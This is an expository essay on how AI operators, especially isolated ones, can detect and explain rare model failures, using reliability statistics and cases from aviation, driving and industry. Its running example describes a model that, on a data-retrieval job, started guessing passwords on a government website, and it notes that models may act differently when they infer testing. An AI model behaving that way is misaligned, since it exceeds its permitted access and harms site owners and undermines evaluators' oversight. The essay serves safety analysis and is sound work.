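# Learning from Rare Failures: Why a Lone Operator Sees Too Few to Find Their Causes

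## What does it take to learn from a rare failure?

Organizations learn mostly from experience. When something goes wrong, people work out why and change how they do the job. This works well enough for failures that happen every week. But the most serious failures may happen so rarely, once in a decade or once in a million operations, that a single organization sees only a handful or none. Organizational researchers have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, using cases that include coal mines, railroads and the space shuttle. It has recently become a practical problem for the people who run large AI models, which perform huge numbers of tasks and on rare occasions do something dangerous.

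Suppose a group obtains a copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, and secretly runs it on its own servers. Over six months, the group gives the model 300,000 jobs. In one of them, the model is sent to collect some figures from a government website, cannot reach the page, and starts trying passwords. None of them works. Someone in the group happens to read the record the next morning and is alarmed. The group is imaginary, but *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) mentions real AI agents that attempted to hack government websites while doing ordinary data retrieval.

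Each of the group's jobs is a *run*, one use of the model on one task or conversation, and the written record of a run is a *transcript*. The 300,000 runs make up the group's *exposure*, the amount of operation in which the failure could have occurred. An airline would count its exposure in flights, and a nuclear utility in reactor-years. The attempted break-in is a *near miss*, an event that could well have ended in harm but did not, partly by chance. In this case, the password happened to be strong. The near miss arose from a *hazard*, a condition that can cause harm whether or not it has yet done so, such as a model with an open internet connection and nobody watching it.

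The group is a *lone operator* because it runs a hazardous system without exchanging incident information with others. It is also a *covert operator* because it hides that it runs the system. Many lone operators are not covert. A company can advertise its product openly and still keep its failures to itself, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

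Before anyone can learn from a rare failure, the failure must occur, someone must recognize it, and someone must explain it. Explaining it means understanding the conditions that caused it well enough to change them.

The group got past the first step by luck. If the model does this once in 300,000 runs on average, a second group with the same model and workload would have a better than one-in-three chance of seeing nothing in six months, and would then have no reason to suspect a problem. The first group was also partly lucky to recognize the failure. Hardly anyone reads 300,000 transcripts, so evaluators typically inspect large samples with automated tools, which miss some failures. If one of the passwords had worked, the model would have returned the right figures, and the transcript might have looked like an ordinary success.

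The group is stuck on explaining the failure because one transcript is consistent with many causes. The wording of the request may have pushed the model to persist, or the website's error message may have. The cause may also be a habit from training that shows only when a job is about to fail. Or this run may have differed from a thousand similar ones only by chance.

*Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly* (Beck and Plowman, 2009) lists the stages that most models of organizational learning share: an organization scans for data, interprets them, acts, and readjusts in response to feedback. Scanning roughly matches recognition, and interpretation matches explanation. Beck and Plowman stress that organizations have habitual ways of interpreting events, often passed down by their leaders, and so easily miss what is new about a rare one. These stages begin once there is an event to notice,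 and many operators never reach that point with a failure that occurs once in several years.

### Running a model, and running it again

An engineer investigating a strange failure will usually try to reproduce it. This is easy to try with a language model, but the method is hard to rely on.

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many connected nodes. Numbers called *weights* set the strength of each connection. During training, as Bengio and colleagues explain, an algorithm adjusts the weights over an immense number of examples until the model performs well. Nobody writes instructions for the behavior, so what happened with the passwords can't be traced to a line of code. Anyone with the weights and enough specialized chips can run the model. For a job like the website one, the model also needs *scaffolding*, the surrounding software that gives it a browser, a memory and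 other tools. Behavior can depend on the scaffolding as much as on the model, and a thief who copies the weights may well not get the scaffolding.

The model writes its output one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce quite different transcripts. Operators can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token, but the output still varies in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this remaining variation to how busy the server is. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers. Adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change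 which token is chosen. This also happens on privately owned hardware. Engineers can prevent it by rewriting the calculations so that the order doesn't depend on the batch.

So a lone operator with some skill can get repeatable output, but an exact repeat only shows the same failure again. To find the cause, the group has to go back to some point in the transcript, change one detail, and see whether the model still tries to get the passwords. This is called *resampling*. Because the model picks each token partly by chance, one try in each condition proves very little.

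A single prompt can produce both ordinary answers and very rare odd ones. Xun and colleagues took 20 short prompts from real users and drew 50 million answers to each from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They checked every answer for seven behaviors, including profanity and stray Chinese characters, which gave 140 pairs of prompt and behavior. In 108 pairs, the behavior appeared at least 500 times, at frequencies from about one in ten answers to about one in 100,000. In the other 32, it appeared fewer than 500 times, if at all. A simple text search can spot these behaviors, but it can't spot an attempted break-in.

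Before releasing a model, developers look for dangerous behavior by giving it prompts and examining what it does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, describes the usual test prompts as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real ones, chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such tests are useful for seeing how a model behaves under stress, but they are a weak guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, because the prompts are narrow and deliberately unrepresentative, and because models sometimes infer that they are being tested and act differently. Bengio and colleagues call the mismatch between test results and real use the "evaluation gap". People use a released model far more often than its testers did, and with more varied inputs, so a behavior too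 rare to show up in testing can appear after release.

Williams and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. They argue that with a representative set of conversations, coverage depends largely on simulating enough of them and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehavior. These steps can make a rare failure occur in the laboratory and help a developer recognize it. Explaining the failure is a separate task, because a developer can measure precisely how often a model misbehaves without knowing why.

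### What counts as learning

In the standard definition, which comes from sociology, organizations learn "by encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior" (Levitt and March, 1988, *Organizational Learning*). Routines here include rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, along with the beliefs and culture that surround them. If the group bars its model from government websites, the ban is a routine, and so is a shared belief that this model gets pushy when a page will not load. A routine outlasts the people who made it but does not preserve the history behind it. Someone who joins the group next year inherits the ban and may never hear about the passwords.

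The definition doesn't require the lesson to be true. Levitt and March use the term *superstitious learning* for cases where people have a compelling sense that they have learned something but are wrong about the link between their actions and the outcomes. Suppose the group adds a sentence to the model's standing instructions telling it to respect access controls, and three months pass without another attempt. The fix will feel proven, but at a rate of one attempt in 300,000 runs, three months without one were more likely than not even if the sentence did nothing.

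An organization can also learn a lesson that is true but too narrow. *After the Storm Has Passed* (Lee, Lampel and Shapira, 2020) describes three accidents at the oil company BP. In 2005 an accident at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. In 2006 one of its pipelines in Alaska leaked for five days, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11. BP improved safety in refining after the first accident and in pipeline operations after the second. According to the paper, it missed a company-wide culture that sacrificed safety for profit. BP had no trouble recognizing the failures, only explaining them. Some allowance for hindsight seems fair, because after only two accidents, one in a refinery and one in a pipeline, a common cause was one of several possible explanations.

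With even less to go on, people fall back on what they already think. Starbuck (2009), in *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, reports that learners facing a rare event tend to see idiosyncrasies and outside interference, which suppresses learning across the organization. Uncertainty also leads to wishful thinking and reliance on prior beliefs. Members of the group who trusted their model will call the transcript a fluke, while those who distrusted the model will look at the same transcript and say they knew all along.

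### Two ways of looking at a rare event

A *rare event* is one for which a single organization sees few cases or none in the period that matters to it. Rarity therefore depends on exposure. A failure that occurs once in 300,000 runs is rare for the group, but a service that handles a million runs a day would have about three such failures daily.

*Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) distinguishes two views of rare events. In the first, a rare event is a probability estimate, which people usually calculate from how often the event happens. In the second, it is an occasion for *sensemaking*, the process of working out what happened and what it means. This process begins when particular features of the event stand out to the people involved.

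The group's transcript is almost no use for estimating a rate, since the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower than one in 300,000. For sensemaking, though, it may be the most instructive thing the group has seen all year. Conversely, when a model misnames a file once in 50,000 runs, the event is rare by count, but nobody will meet to discuss it. Using the same framework, Mahfouz, Labib and colleagues (2019) add in *Operationalizing Learning from Rare Events* that a rare event can trigger learning and also change how well the organization is able to learn later. If alarm over the passwords leads the group to build a proper monitoring tool, the tool may be more useful than anything the group concludes about the passwords.

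### Other people's failures, and imagined ones

An organization can learn from its own failures, from other people's, or from imagined or simulated ones. Levitt and March discuss all three and are pessimistic about the first because of what they call "the paucity of experience": an organization's history contains too few cases for the complexity of what it has to understand, particularly when its environment changes fast or holds many dangers that are each very unlikely. Both conditions apply to a frontier model in daily use. Serious accidents also set off disputes over responsibility and liability, which make it harder to draw conclusions from the few cases there are.

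An operator can enlarge its sample by studying other operators' failures. Lee and colleagues point out that the aircraft industry spends heavily on analyzing crashes and uses the results to improve design and operations. Operators are *pooling* when they combine their incident records so that all of them can learn from the larger set. Mahfouz and colleagues call dangers "unknown knowns" when an organization's own analysts don't know about them but others do. A lone operator can read what reaches the newspapers, but the dangers that other operators have discovered and discussed only among themselves remain unknown knowns.

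Levitt and March warn that when pooled cases are not independent, organizations gain less from combining them and tend to exaggerate how much experience supports a lesson. Part of what each organization hears from the others repeats what it already knew. Ten companies that all run the same weights can learn a lot about that one model by pooling their cases, but they should be slower to generalize to the next model.

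The remaining option is for organizations to write hypothetical histories, accounts of events that might have happened. These draw on a richer and less politically charged set of interpretations, but they also introduce errors because they are hypothetical. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines this and other ways of learning from very infrequent events. With an AI model, unlike an airline or a refinery, whoever holds the weights can run the website job ten thousand more times without harming anyone, provided the website is fake. However, the model may not treat a fake website as it would a real one, and Williams and colleagues name the realism of simulated tools as a central challenge for their own method.

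### The claim

Isolation seems to leave an operator unable to learn the causes of rare failures. The argument is that a lone operator has too little exposure to encounter most of the failures that matter, no outside reports to guide its search, and too few cases to separate causes from coincidence when it does find something.

Each part of the argument is open to dispute. Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily generate more exposure by simulation, if the simulations are good enough. A single well-documented event may teach more than the count suggests. Pooling can only help to the extent that other operators recognize and explain their own failures, and BP did not manage this, though it had every reason to try.

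The claim is also limited to finding causes. The group with the alarming transcript could immediately remove that particular hazard by cutting its model off from the internet, even without knowing why the model tried the passwords. But it would not know what else the same cause might produce.

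## How many runs does it take to see a rare failure, and how many failures to find its cause?

Suppose that a model has the same small chance *p* of a certain failure on every run, and that no run affects any other. A single run then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n runs all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Safety engineers have long used this formula. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied it to programs such as flight controls, which take in ten or more inputs a second and could fail on any of them.

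If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs on average, an operator with 10,000 runs should expect to see one case. But the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate per run, so about 37% of such operators will see none (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an operator needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs, which is about 30,000. A 99% chance takes about 46,000.

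The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the failure's rarity, so a failure that occurs once in a million runs takes about three million runs to see with 95% probability. When the number of runs equals 1/p, as with the imagined second group's 300,000 runs, the chance of seeing no failure is about 37%.

These estimates assume that the operator recognizes every failure. If its monitoring catches only half of them, failures look half as frequent as they are, and the operator needs 60,000 runs instead of 30,000.

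### What a clean record shows

An operator that has seen no failures can use the same formula in reverse to find the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean record. ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n runs have a 5% chance of all being clean when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

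Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded the profession of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when endoscopic surgery was booming and surgeons were reporting series of operations without any deaths. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above 3%. The rule is a good approximation for more than 30 operations. At 30, it gives a bound of 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

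If an operator runs a model 10,000 times without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the operator plans a million runs next year, that clean record is compatible with 300 failures among them.

The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what else the operator knows about the system.

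Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider how long a failure-free record is likely to last. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a period without failures gives only even odds of another such period of the same length, so after 10,000 clean runs, a failure in the next 10,000 is as likely as not.

The rule of three can also mislead when operators compare or combine risks, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If two operators each have 10,000 runs, one with no failures might report the upper bound, 3 in 10,000, while one with a single failure reports its average, 1 in 10,000. The operator that had the failure then looks safer, unless the reader notices that one number is an upper bound and the other is an average. Combining risks by adding their bounds can exaggerate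 the total. An operator that has seen none of ten dangerous behaviors in n runs can put the upper bound on their total risk at 3/n, because every run was free of all ten. Adding ten separate bounds of 3/n would inflate it to 30/n.

### From a failure to its cause

One failure is enough to show that a danger exists. An operator needs several to find the cause by looking for what they have in common, because failures also share some features by chance.

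Suppose the group records 20 yes-or-no features of every run, such as whether the request mentioned a deadline, whether the job started at night and whether the web page was in English. Suppose also that the features are unrelated to the failure and independent of each other, and that each is present in half of all runs. A single failure will have about ten of them. The chance that three failures all have a particular feature is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, so three failures share 20/8 = 2.5 features on average. For ten failures the chance is one in 1,024, and they share about 0.02 features on average.

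If the real cause is a 21st feature, three failures typically leave three or four suspects and no grounds for choosing among them. In this *small-sample problem*, an operator has too few failures to estimate how often they happen or to tell their causes from coincidence. The table also shows how many runs an operator would need for a 95% chance of seeing that many failures, if the failure occurs once in 10,000 runs.

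| Failures seen | Irrelevant features present in all of them, on average | Chance that there are no such features | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 1 in a million | 30,000 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 53% | 92,000 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 98% | 157,000 |

On these assumptions, finding the cause takes about five times as many runs as seeing the failure once.

A real transcript has far more than 20 features, but ruling out the extra ones takes few additional failures. Each additional failure halves the number of features that the failures share by accident, so an operator that doubles its list of features needs only one more failure to make up for it. With 1,000 features, ten failures share about one by accident, and 16 share almost none. Features that are present in nearly every run are harder to rule out. If each of the 20 were present in 90% of runs, ten failures would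 still share about seven of them.

An operator has plenty of successful runs to compare with the failures, and these show how common each feature is. If 90% of successful runs had a browser open, then finding one open in every failure is weak evidence that it was the cause. The comparison is most powerful when the cause is unusual. A feature present in 1% of successful runs has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in all three of three failures by coincidence, so three failures may well be enough to identify it.

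A cause that is present in many runs is harder to identify, and no number of successful runs makes up for having too few failures. Even if the operator knows precisely that a feature is present in half of all runs, three failures will all have it by chance one time in eight. Successful runs with the feature don't rule it out as the cause either. Suppose the failure happens only when the feature is present. If one run in 10,000 fails overall, 4,999 of every 5,000 runs with the feature will still succeed.

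Now suppose there are two causes instead of one, each present in half of all runs and each producing five of the ten failures. Then no feature has to be present in all ten. Each real cause will be present in seven or eight: the five it produced and, by chance, about half of the other five. But among 20 irrelevant features, three or four will also be present in at least seven failures by chance, so the real causes no longer stand out, even with ten failures to compare.

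This situation seems to be normal in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini describe a new program as having many faults, some of which cause failures much more often than others. Testers find the frequent ones early, leaving many that rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. These data can't settle whether a language model's rare failures also come from many small causes or from a few broad habits, but an operator that assumes a single cause is taking a risk.

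### Ten operators together

Suppose ten operators each run the same model 10,000 times, and a particular failure occurs in one run in 10,000 on average. Each operator expects to see one failure, but has about a 37% chance of seeing none, about a 37% chance of seeing exactly one, and only an 8% chance of seeing three or more. If they pool their records, they expect ten failures, with a 97% chance of at least five and about a one in 22,000 chance of none.

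An operator with only one failure has about ten coincidental features to sort through, but almost no coincidental feature appears in all ten failures. Comparing the failures takes no extra runs, but the operators have to exchange details. If they share only their failure counts, they can estimate the failure rate much better but learn nothing more about the cause. To find the cause, they need the features of the failed runs and of enough successful runs for comparison.

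Pooling helps less when the systems differ. If the failure requires a browser, and only two of the ten operators give their model one, the expected number of failures in the pool is two instead of ten. And if each operator has its own scaffolding and each failure has its own cause, the pool contains ten causes with one example of each. The members then know about more dangers but can't explain any of them better than before. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

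Differences between operators can also help identify a cause. If all the failures come from the two operators with browsers, the cause may be the browser or something else that sets those two apart. Systems that look different may also fail for similar reasons. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, in which programmers wrote 27 separate versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others. The result was bad news for engineers who hoped that separate versions would catch each other's mistakes, but it is mildly encouraging for pooling, because it suggests that failures seen by operators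 of different models may have some causes in common.

Clustering is a more serious problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the chance that a run fails depends on whether the previous one did. Suppose that after a failure the next run also fails 90% of the time, perhaps because an operator keeps resubmitting the same broken job. Failures then come in bursts of ten on average. If the overall failure rate is still one in 10,000, there is only one burst per 100,000 runs on average. The ten operators together should expect a single burst, and they have a 37% chance of seeing no failures, the same chance one operator had without clustering. The ten failures in a burst share the same job, website and afternoon, so they are little more useful for finding the cause than a single failure. A record with no failures is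 also weaker evidence of reliability, because the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 30/n.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

The argument that experience alone cannot reveal very rare failures developed in the early 1990s and concerned computers in aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They note that this standard is not absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets it. Someone with no prior beliefs about the system would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of running for another billion without one.

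Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy of the system, testers would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, so pooling exposure helps a great deal but can still leave the test too long to be practical. They add that stopping at the first failure, the shortest possible test, leaves very large statistical errors.

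Fixing each fault as it appears does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to the failure rates of a small test program as its programmers removed bugs, and extended the line until the program was reliable enough for an airliner. The programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of running to appear.

One exception, which bears on AI, is a system that rarely receives inputs in real use but that testers can run quickly. Such a system is much easier to check. If it handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years become 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because flight controls are nothing like them. A language model can be, since an operator can run many copies at once on simulated jobs and use statistical methods to learn more from those runs. In *Validation of ultra-high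 dependability…* (2011), a look back at their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. They thought the doubt was now about whether the test setup was realistic and whether the method for judging the results could be trusted. They also called for a collective effort to gather knowledge about whole classes of systems, and for ways to counter the commercial incentives to keep such knowledge secret.

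The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, with 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to go that far.

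More informative questions take far more driving to answer. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. They would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, if they were. The mileage is manageable for crashes of any severity, since a fleet could show that its crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash.

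Derek Jones, a software engineer, objected to the assumption of only 100 cars on a system safety mailing list in December 2025. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and called the 400-year figure "just silly". Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to be allowed into mass use, which is a different question from whether a car already in mass use has proved safe.

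The reply is fair, but one company has since driven almost the distance that seemed out of reach for a test fleet. By June 2026 Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which leaves about three. So one operator, if it is large enough, can drive far enough to compare rates of serious crashes, though Waymo had to put its cars into service to do so. Three crashes are also few from which to work out causes by comparison. Waymo's roughly 80 crashes in which an airbag went off offer much more to work with, if they have the same causes as the deadly ones.

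### Prior knowledge in place of failures

All of these calculations use only the operator's own record. In practice, engineers also know how they built a system, what checks it passed and how similar systems have behaved. In Bayesian statistics, the operator can use this knowledge to set a *prior*, its estimate of how probable each possible failure rate is before it sees any runs. It then updates these probabilities as the runs come in.

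Hardly anyone can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that forcing people to do so introduces assumptions they can't justify, and that these may largely determine the result when there are few or no failures. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, requires an operator to state only its confidence that the system meets some engineering goal and a floor below which the failure rate can't plausibly go. Many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion.

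For a record without failures, the formula is short. Let θ be the operator's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε. After n clean runs, its confidence that the rate is below some less demanding level p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, and the developers aimed for once in a million. If the operator was already 50% confident that the developers had met their target, it needs about 29,700 runs without a failure, almost the same as without any prior. With 90% prior confidence it needs about 7,500, and with 10% it needs 52,000. For self-driving cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the test mileage to a feasible level.

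The saving depends, among other things, on the failure rate staying constant and on runs being independent. The rate may change if the operator updates the model or gives it new kinds of work, and runs aren't independent if failures cluster. Researchers have extended the method to relax both assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that carries over evidence from before a system was changed, and a scheme for deploying vehicles in stages so that safe operation at each stage supports the next.

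The remaining assumption, that the operator has good grounds for its prior, is the hardest to meet. According to Zhao and colleagues, initial confidence should come essentially from the fraction of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. A lone operator has only the published part of other people's experience with such systems. Littlewood and Strigini show that even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion about it can expect only an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed again. Machine learning makes this harder because it rules out most of the established ways of gaining confidence in a design. Zhao and colleagues suggest resting the prior on simple safety devices that engineers can check by conventional means, such as a monitor that brings a car to a safe stop.

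*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when choosing a prior, "it is better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic number can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. It recommends putting all the available information into a full prior. This seems right for an operator with good information, but an operator with little would have to invent most of the prior, and the conservative method at least limits the damage. After three decades of work on the problem, Strigini concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

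Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of failures needed to find a cause. In the example with 20 features, each failure that has a given feature doubles the odds that the feature is the cause rather than a coincidence. Background knowledge that makes one feature 128 times as plausible as its rivals therefore has the same effect as seven failures, so an operator with that knowledge could need only three failures instead of ten. But if the operator wrongly rules out the real cause at the start and leaves it off the list of features, seeing more failures will not correct the mistake.

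## How can an organization learn from one event, or from none?

An operator that will never see ten failures can try to learn more from the one it has, or study failures that almost happened. March, Sproull and Tamuz described both strategies in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, published in a management journal in 1991. Hospitals face the same problem, and a medical journal reprinted the paper in 2003. March and colleagues warn that the methods they observed may not ensure agreement, true beliefs, better performance or even the organization's survival.

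Organizations concentrate on a few of their rare events, the ones they consider critical. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* lists three things that make an event critical. The first is its place in the course of history, which an accident has if it changes what comes after it, for example by leading to a new law. The second is its place in the development of belief, which it has if it changes what people think about the system, as the password attempt did for anyone in the group who had thought the model harmless. The third is its power as a metaphor, which it has if its name becomes shorthand for a whole class of dangers, as "Chernobyl" has. An event can be critical in any of these ways without being typical, so the failure everyone remembers may have had an unusual cause, while a more common cause produces incidents too dull for anyone to discuss.

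### Getting more out of one event

One strategy is to experience the event "richly". Beck and Plowman build their own model on this idea and describe three ways to do it.

An organization can notice more aspects of an event while it is still going on. Its members keep asking what the event means today, what it may mean tomorrow and how their own response is changing what they believe. They learn from handling the event as well as from its outcome. In the group with the alarming transcript, someone might note how long it took to find out which other websites the model had visited, and whether anyone knew how to stop the model. The group could discover serious weaknesses of its own this way, even if nobody ever finds out why the model tried the passwords.

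An organization can also collect more interpretations of an event by asking a larger and more varied group of people. Each explanation of the password attempt suggests a different precaution, so hearing several gives the organization more precautions to choose from. March and colleagues call the result a "mosaic of conflicting lessons".

Finally, members can judge the same outcome by different preferences. Someone who wanted the figures sees a failed job, someone who fears the police sees a narrow escape, and someone who cares about the website's owners sees a wrong that was just as serious even though the password held. Whether the event was a failure, and how serious a failure, depends on what the organization values, and members may not discover that they disagree about this until they have to judge an actual event.

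A richer description also picks up more coincidences. Recording 1,000 irrelevant features of the failed run instead of 20 would leave about 500 possible causes instead of ten. More detail helps when it shows how one step led to the next. Suppose the website's error page showed the name of the software behind it, and the model then looked up that software's default password and typed it in. That sequence makes the time of day and the deadline look irrelevant, and the group could see this without a second failure. It is still only a candidate explanation, because the model may have met the same error page a hundred times before and given up.

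Learning while the event unfolds is also biased. According to *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, people who make decisions in organizations tend to expect too much of their decisions, so the early lessons favor the chosen action more than the later ones will. People often miss this contradiction between early and later lessons because the real results come late and are hard to interpret.

### Histories that did not happen

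The other strategy is to simulate experience. March and colleagues treat the events that happened as a small sample of all those that could have. A *near-history* is an event that almost happened. A *hypothetical history* is a possible event that people construct from what they know about the system.

Aviation is their main example of near-histories. Midair collisions are too rare to teach an airline much, but pilots report many more cases of two aircraft coming dangerously close. A US government table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, gives 16 annual counts, of which the highest is 758 and the latest is 162. Officials classed 15 of those 162 as critical, meaning that chance, rather than anything a pilot did, prevented the collision. Even 15 cases in a year would allow the kind of comparison for which three failures are too few.

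The cases are harder to interpret than to count. March and colleagues point out that every time a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the danger is real and that the system copes with it. The event itself doesn't determine which lesson to draw, and psychologists have since run experiments on which one people prefer. The counts are also ambiguous. Pilots decide whether to file a report, so a drop from 758 to 162 could mean that flying became safer, that pilots reported less, or both.

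Someone also has to decide what counts as almost failing. Two aircraft that pass 100 feet apart have clearly come close to colliding. It is less clear whether a model that tries a password and fails has come close to a break-in, because that depends on how many websites have passwords it could guess.

A hypothetical history makes such judgments explicit. The group has never seen a successful break-in, but it can divide one into steps it has some information about. Suppose a web page fails to load in one run in 1,000, the model guesses passwords in one of every 300 such runs, and one website in 50 has a password the model would guess. Multiplying these rates gives one break-in per 15 million runs. At its current pace, the group would wait 25 years on average to see one, so it has learned something about an event it will probably never observe.

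How much it has learned depends on the accuracy of the inputs. The figure of one in 300 is based on a single case, with a 95% interval from about one in 54 to one in 12,000. That uncertainty alone means the estimate could be anywhere from roughly one break-in in 3 million runs to one in 600 million. The multiplication also assumes that the model is as likely to try passwords on a well-protected site as on a weak one. If the error pages that invite guessing are mostly on neglected sites, half of the model's attempts might succeed instead of one in 50, and break-ins would be 25 times as frequent as the group thinks. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this. Someone has to know or suspect that neglected sites tend to have both weak protection and error pages that invite guessing.

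An operator of an AI model can also run its hypothetical histories by resampling a transcript, which replays an event with one detail changed. An airline can do this in a flight simulator, but a company can't replay a decision about buying a particular bank to find out whether it chose correctly.

### Agreement and truth

March and colleagues judge these methods by two standards, *reliability* and *validity*. Learning is reliable when an organization's members reach a shared, stable account of what happened. It is valid when that account is correct, so that people can use it to predict and control what happens next.

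An organization needs beliefs that are both shared and true. If every member of the group has a private theory about the passwords, nobody can write a rule that the others will follow, and next year's members will inherit nothing. A shared but wrong theory lets members act together but leaves the hazard in place. It can still be useful. A group that wrongly blames government websites and bans them will prevent some break-ins, since the model can't attack sites it never visits.

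Pursuing one standard can damage the other. Once everyone agrees on an explanation, people stop looking for the contradictory cases that would correct it. Encouraging people to keep proposing new explanations makes it harder to settle on any of them or to teach them to newcomers. Rare events make this conflict worse because there are few new cases to test the explanations against. A team that disagrees about a weekly failure can wait a month and see who was right, but if the failure comes once in ten years, the team will probably settle the matter by seniority, persuasion or fatigue.

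### Why one event moves some people and not others

Starbuck is more pessimistic. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* concludes that effective learning from rare events is uncommon. It also concludes that people's reactions depend most on what they already believed and how strongly, so those who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn.

Strong prior beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose the password attempt is ten times as likely if the model has a lasting habit of this kind as it would be if the attempt were a fluke. A group member who gave such a habit a 50% chance beforehand should now be 91% sure of it, while one who gave it a 1% chance should go up only to 9%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same transcript, but they still disagree about whether to do anything. A second, independent attempt would raise their estimates to 99% and 50%. They would soon agree if they saw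 a failure every week, but they may have to wait years for the next one.

Some people would change their minds if they were not performing for others. Starbuck lists "playing to audiences" among the reactions to uncertainty, and a serious failure usually attracts an audience of bosses, regulators or reporters. Some other reactions on the list, such as searching for more data and acting cautiously, are sensible. Starbuck also acknowledges that people and organizations can benefit significantly from actively trying to learn, even though most learning from rare events goes badly.

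### Becoming confident without becoming competent

Superstitious learning is worse than learning nothing, because people who think they have learned stop looking for the cause. Levitt and March trace much of it to situations where the result looks the same whatever the organization does. In very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so whatever the organization happened to do early gets the credit and becomes fixed. In very bad times, every routine fails, and the organization keeps switching between them to no purpose.

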